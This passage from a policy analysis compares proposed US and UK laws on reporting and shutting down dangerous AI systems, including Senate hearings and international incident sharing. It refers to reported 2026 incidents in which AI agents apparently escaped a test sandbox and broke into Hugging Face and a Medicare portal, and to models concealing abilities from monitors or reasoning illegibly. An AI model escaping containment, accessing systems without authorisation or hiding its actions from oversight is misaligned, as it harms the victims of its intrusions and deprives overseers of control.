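### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for companies that offer very powerful AI systems to others. The companies would have to be able to shut those systems down, and would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

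If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help later investigators. The department would have to check that the company had obeyed. Officials could also demand documents and testimony. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

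The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

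The bill requires actual harm only for the category of unintended conduct, so in this respect it is much broader than California's law. But it excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the main incidents of 2026 all began in tests. Even the agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so during an internal evaluation.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on someone else's servers are no longer in one. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could cite that phrase to avoid reporting.

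The exclusion was probably an oversight. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in, but the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the announcement, so the drafters evidently had other dangers in mind. They could fix it by adding that the exclusion ends as soon as an agent acts on a person or system outside the test.

### A better reporting bill

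Moran's less famous House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), deals with reporting in more detail. Its text dates from June, before the summer's disclosures, but it fits them better than the more famous bill does. Developers would report to the Department of Commerce, which would first decide which models the law covers.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
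| Reports go to | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 7 days after knowing or reasonably believing that it happened |
| Incidents in tests | Excluded | Included, with a narrow exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit |
| Near misses | No separate category | Included if the risk was serious and only luck or an outsider prevented harm |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day |
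| Use of a report against the company | No express ban | Banned, except to enforce the reporting duty |
| Duty to warn the victim | No | No |

Under Moran's bill, reportable behaviour includes an apparent attempt by a model to gain unauthorised access to a system, even if it does no damage. The Medicare break-in would have been reportable if Commerce had designated the model involved. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 19 August, 22 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the US government, and the bill does not expressly provide for passing it to a foreign government.

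The near-miss category seems to fit AISI's July incident, in which a student and a suspicious maintainer, rather than the developer's safeguards, stopped the attack. But the category applies only if the harm would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and malicious code in one small project might not meet that test.

The bill also requires an early report followed by updates. Reports must give the date the developer discovered the problem, which the OECD's form has no field for. The date would let officials measure how long companies take to report a problem.

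The protection for companies is very broad. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still act to prevent a danger, and the company would remain liable if someone proved the facts independently. Keeping a prompt report out of court seems a fair exchange for learning about an incident early. Barring its use in regulation goes too far, because one of the main reasons to collect reports is to find out which companies need stricter rules.

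Congress could also make matters worse by overriding state laws without adequately replacing them. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. California might then be unable to widen its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing ties this ban to the bill's federal duties. The ban could therefore survive if a court struck down those duties.

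Trahan published an outline in November that would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that no revised bill had followed. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Lieu will be part of the House Democratic leadership.

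### Senate inquiries and a voluntary accord

Congress can investigate without passing a law. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and asked for documents by 1 October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, he wrote that the company had "redacted many important details" and had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected signs of trouble.

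The complaint about redactions is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' statement that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Hawley had a stronger basis for asking about the decision to continue, which those investigators had not examined. OpenAI responded to the senators' criticism by citing its "extensive investigation" and published report, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senate committees can order witnesses to testify, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was only invited to Hawley's hearing on 30 September, and he declined.

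Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what the most advanced models can do, how well their safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. Several senators supported more public reporting.

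Painter's proposals would help other developers and testers learn from an incident and help outsiders notice patterns. They would work less well where a company's own decisions were at fault, because the company would still choose which facts to present. In July, METR made a more demanding call for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes. Investigators would need access to much more than a published report.

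Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told the hearing that researchers studying an OpenAI model the previous year had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. If such reasoning becomes common, a law that requires companies to keep their agents' chains of thought will preserve records that investigators cannot read. Hobbhahn therefore wanted developers to keep their models' reasoning open to human inspection.

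The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) argues that the government should look for systemic failures to inform regulation. That is a better aim than finding out only what went wrong at OpenAI, because the faulty tests Irregular built affected four developers.

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could improve how a company handles an incident, but none of them requires the company to report it to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal told the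 hearing that companies could decide to stop being morally bound.

CAISI, the federal body with the most relevant expertise, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The renaming did not give it the power to demand a company's records. Its budget is about $10 million a year, and it would need many more staff to investigate an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack.

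Other proposals would give the work to security agencies. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Senator Mark Warner wants companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. These agencies have skilled staff and can handle secrets, but testing before release might not catch an attack by a research model that the company never planned to release.

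### Britain's unfinished promise

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 the government had not brought a bill to Parliament to do this, a delay that LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised. A government update on AI published on 7 September 2026 did not list one.

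A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which would give companies and victims one place to report incidents. Because the committee was concerned with human rights in general, the regulator would presumably also handle matters such as unfair automated decisions and surveillance, and it would need a specialist unit for agent incidents. The same regulator could end up both collecting frank reports and punishing the companies that sent them.

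The British government has moved closer to legislation but has not committed to a general AI law. Its October amendment on AI incidents is not yet law, and it has promised only to examine how companies might report near misses. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

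According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement gives AISI no new legal powers. IBTimes UK described his plan as "requiring developers to be transparent about risks and report incidents", which is stronger than the official announcement.

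Voluntary reporting looks inadequate given AISI's own advice. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI told Burnham in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. If safeguards may fail, the government needs to hear about failures even when companies would prefer to keep them private.

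### Should the institute investigate?

If Britain creates a reporting duty, putting AISI in charge of it would be the simplest choice. LabourList's article argued that the institute's technical expertise made it well suited to be the regulator. AISI's replays of the July attack showed that it can understand these cases. The Jakarta Post reported that in AISI's hardest cyber test, two OpenAI models behaved in a way the institute had not seen before, carrying out what it called original and experimental security research. An official without this experience might miss the important parts of a record of such behaviour.

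A new body would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as AISI, and might hire many of them away from it. It would also need time to build secure systems for handling transcripts and to earn the companies' trust. AISI already has both, as its arrangement with Anthropic showed.

AISI depends on companies' cooperation to see new models before their release. If its staff could open an investigation based on something they noticed during a cooperative test, the companies' lawyers would have good reason to limit what those staff saw. Anthropic and OpenAI might still grant access but discuss their problems informally less often. Giving AISI investigative powers could therefore reduce the early warnings the country receives.

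Parliament could respond by making access compulsory. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would give ministers influence over models that companies want to sell in Britain, but much less over a research model that stays on servers in the United States, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The reported White House request in September to withhold models from British testers also suggests that American companies may face pressure from their own government that British law cannot remove.

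The July incident raises a more serious objection. If AISI had had a legal power to investigate, it would have been responsible for judging its own mistakes. It could have stood aside, but someone else with the same legal powers would then have had to take over.

AISI could also have a conflict of interest over incidents outside its own tests. If a model it had tested before release later broke into a hospital's systems, AISI's investigators would have to examine whether their colleagues had missed a warning sign. The public might not know that AISI had tested the model.

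A separate body should investigate serious incidents. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* have called for a new US federal agency to do this, warning that "luck is no substitute for the law". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue for giving authorities investigative powers, without insisting on a new agency, because authorities often cannot know which details matter until after a serious event.

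Their July list of unanswered questions about the Hugging Face break-in supports the case for a separate investigator. Some concern the model and how hard it was to escape the sandbox. Many others concern people: whether the company had seen similar incidents before, how long it took to detect the attack, how quickly it told those affected, and how it decided when to restart testing. Answering these requires interviews and internal documents, which an experienced accident investigator may be better at obtaining than a specialist in testing models.

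An AI investigator could begin with a small permanent staff and borrow specialists from AISI for most cases, or from another country's institute when AISI was involved. England's health service offers a precedent for such a body. Its Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began work in 2017 as part of the health service's own oversight system, and in 2023 an independent body with legal powers replaced it. The new body can require evidence, but the law restricts the disclosure of what people tell it so that staff can speak openly about mistakes.

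The best argument for leaving the work to existing organisations is that a public body might take much longer than OpenAI's outside investigators did. But the international rules for air accidents call for a preliminary report within 30 days. A similar deadline would have produced an official account of the Hugging Face attack by mid-August, even if the explanation had come much later.

AISI would still be the natural place to receive routine reports in Britain. Its specialists could recognise when two companies had the same problem and warn others, and receiving reports would conflict less with AISI's testing than investigating incidents would. Reports about AISI's own tests should go directly to the investigator. A regulator separate from both AISI and the investigator could impose fines, including for failing to report.

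The American bills combine these jobs differently. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would receive reports, investigate, order shutdowns and impose fines. This arrangement might work well in an emergency, when one department needs to act at once, but it would discourage companies from admitting mistakes. The legal protection in Moran's reporting bill would ease this concern. Commerce already houses CAISI's parent agency. Neither bill creates an investigator independent of the department receiving the reports.

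Like the EU AI Act, both bills leave out organisations, such as AISI, that only test models made by others. Any law on agent incidents should require a report from whoever was running the agent, even if that was a government body.

### Sharing incidents across borders

An agent can attack a system in another country without anyone intending to cross a border. The Medicare case shows that news of such an attack can travel slowly even between allies. A similar delay between rivals could be dangerous, because a government that finds an American agent inside its power grid may assume that the American government sent it.

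On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, along with a wider dialogue. The Americans call the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. They could use the channel without telling the public, so a lack of news would not show that it had failed.

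The channel could help if it let one government quickly tell the other that an attack came from a company's test and that the company was stopping it. But the government would have to know this first. Without a federal reporting duty, the US government may learn about an incident only when a company chooses to disclose it or a victim complains. A direct line to Beijing would not have helped during the week OpenAI took to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack.

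It is also unclear how much the United States or China would want to reveal. Several senators at Hawley's hearing worried that stricter American rules would help China catch up. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. If he is right, both governments have an interest in controlling agents, but either might still not admit to an accident in a military or intelligence project.

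Friendly governments have an easier route through an international network that began work in November 2024. Its members include AISI, its counterparts in the United States, Japan, Australia and elsewhere, and the EU AI Office. China is not a member. The network's public work has focused on research and how to test models, including joint tests of AI agents. It does not appear to run a shared register of incidents.

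A register of every incident might be too ambitious at first, because companies give the institutes information in confidence. The members could begin with short, anonymised warnings like those California could send to companies. One such warning could be that a contractor's supposedly isolated tests had internet access.

Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Common definitions would help, since the same event might now count as an incident in one country and not in another. Countries will find it difficult to agree on anything stronger while the American president rejects the need for international guardrails.

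European law may offer a more immediate way to share reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. The largest developers are already legally required to report serious incidents to the Commission. With such agreements, the Commission could warn the US and UK governments about an American company's agents before either country had its own reporting law.
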